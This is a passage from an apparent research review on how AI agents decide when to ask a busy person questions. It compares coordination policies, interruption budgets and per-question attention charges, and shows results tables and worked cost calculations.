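| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Each agent plans as if it had its own person | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236% | 18.2% |
| Always ask, random order | 58.8% | 331% | 30.6% |
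| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% | 28.7% |

The 18 to 31 percent reduction in cost relative to the three simple rules comes mostly from better planning by each agent. Accounting for the other agents reduced cost by only another 1.1 percent, though this rose to 12.1 percent in simulations with 48 tasks. The policy also depends on good estimates of p, α and a. When Wang and colleagues gave it too low an estimate of the person's availability, its cost in one case was 10.3 percent above the optimum, and planning each agent separately worked better on average.

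They also tested the policies with agents running on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. Each agent had to choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver within an unstated time limit. A search returned six documents, most or all of them misleading, while a scripted person answered questions correctly. The agents made no mistakes, so differences in cost came only from the policies.

When the person was available a quarter of the time and a search cost 1.5, the average cost was 40.3 with the pairwise policy and 46.6 when each agent planned separately. Each search had a 24 percent chance of success. For an agent whose other work was done, success would save 0.5 for the answer and 4 for the wait, so the expected saving was 1.08, less than the cost of the search. If one other agent was also waiting for the person, success would save that agent 4 as well, which raised the expected saving to 2.04 and made the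 search worthwhile. With only ten sets of tasks, the measured difference varied widely, but the model predicts a similar difference. When the person was always available, coordination made little or no difference.

### Limits on the number of questions

A simpler way to protect someone's attention is an *interruption budget*, a cap on the number of questions per task. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested budgets of one to three questions with eight models, working one at a time. The tasks involved online shopping and customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. A language model played the user, who began with a general request and gave details only when asked. Questions that company policy required, such as identity checks, didn't count toward the budget.

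To measure the burden on the user, another model rated how readable each question was, out of 20, and how valuable, out of 10. A valuable question asks for something that the task requires, that the user knows, and that the agent can't find in the conversation or look up. The cost of a question is

1 + (1 − readability/20) + (1 − value/10)

A question rated 16 for readability and 8 for value costs 1.4. If its value were only 2, it would cost 2.0.

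Two annotators compared pairs of conversations without seeing these costs. When both conversations had the same number of questions, they found the one with the higher cost more tiring in 75 percent of their judgments, excluding ties. The number of words in the questions predicted their judgments only 57 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Pointless questions seem to tire people more than long ones, although the annotators only read the conversations and didn't answer the questions themselves.

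Without a budget, the agents earned an average task score of 49.4 out of 100, of which about 14 points came from asking questions.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the gain from asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The agents kept 86 to 94 percent of their total score, but this makes the budgets look better than they were, because the agents could earn most of the score without asking anything.

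Some models gained much more from their questions than others. Without a budget, GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than 7 points per unit of attention used, while no other model gained more than 3.3. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points, whereas GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

When agents checked each question against a record of what the user had already said, they needed a further 13 percent less of the user's attention, with little loss of score. The check removed 20 percent of the least valuable questions but only 5 percent of the most valuable. Reviewing questions without the record gave worse results for the same amount of attention.

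### Charging for attention

A cap on each agent's questions doesn't depend on how much the other agents need the person. Wang and colleagues recommend that systems "charge each question for the attention it consumes." Answering a question uses one of the person's available periods, so any question behind it waits another 1/a periods on average. If those questions come from agents that can do nothing else until they get an answer, the rule is

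net worth of asking now = value of the answer − cost of interrupting and answering − (sum of the delay costs per period of the questions held up)/a

Suppose the answer about the time zone is worth 5 and takes attention worth 1, and the developer is available half the time. If no other questions are waiting, asking has a net value of 4. Now suppose two others are waiting, and each period of delay loses 2 for one and 1 for the other. Answering this question first loses another 3/0.5 = 6, which brings its net value to −2, so the agent should let the others go first or use its best guess.

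The charge works differently if the person will answer only a fixed number of questions. Suppose two agents share a budget of three questions. One has questions worth 9, 5 and 1, and the other has questions worth 6, 4 and 2. The best three are worth 9, 6 and 5, and the next best is worth 4. If the system sets the charge per question anywhere between 4 and 5, and each agent asks only the questions worth more than that, they will ask the best three without knowing about each other's questions. An agent with better questions will get more of the budget. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that, when they valued a unit of attention cost at 3 points, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five did best with one.

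### Mistakes, guesses and fatigue

Putting a price on questions works only if agents can estimate accurately what their questions are worth. An agent that is 95 percent confident about the morning flight will value the question at 0.5. If such agents are right only 60 percent of the time, the question is worth 4. Zhang and colleagues gave agents with a budget a rule for estimating a question's value, adapted from Dong and colleagues. With the rule, the agents asked less valuable questions and scored 4.6 points lower while using the same amount of attention. The rule's estimates did not correlate with the judge's ratings of the questions' value. But the adapted rule measured how much an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty, not how much it would improve the result, so the experiment didn't fully test the original rule.

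Putting a price on questions or limiting their number doesn't help when an agent fails to ask. On the shopping tasks, even agents that could ask unlimited questions learned only 31 percent of the requirements that users hadn't mentioned.

In the model by Wang and colleagues, answers are always correct, but a real person may be wrong. If the user's answer about the flight is right 90 percent of the time, following it is worth 9, and the question is worth 3 instead of 4. At 60 percent, the question is worth nothing. Fatigue could lower accuracy. Similarly, people caught fewer dangerous commands after many permission prompts. The charge for a question should then include the harm to later answers. For example, if one more question lowers the accuracy of each of the next ten answers by 1 percentage point, and a correct answer is worth 10, the charge should rise by 1.

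The agents in the model also never act on a guess. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allow for guesses that the user can correct, but only with one agent. With several agents, a wrong guess may save a question now but require a correction later, when other agents are waiting.

In the model, the person also answers at most one question per period, and being available in one period doesn't make them more likely to be available in the next. Real people often answer several questions in one sitting. When they do, agents would do better to have their questions ready before the person arrives, and answering one more question would delay the other answers much less than in the model.
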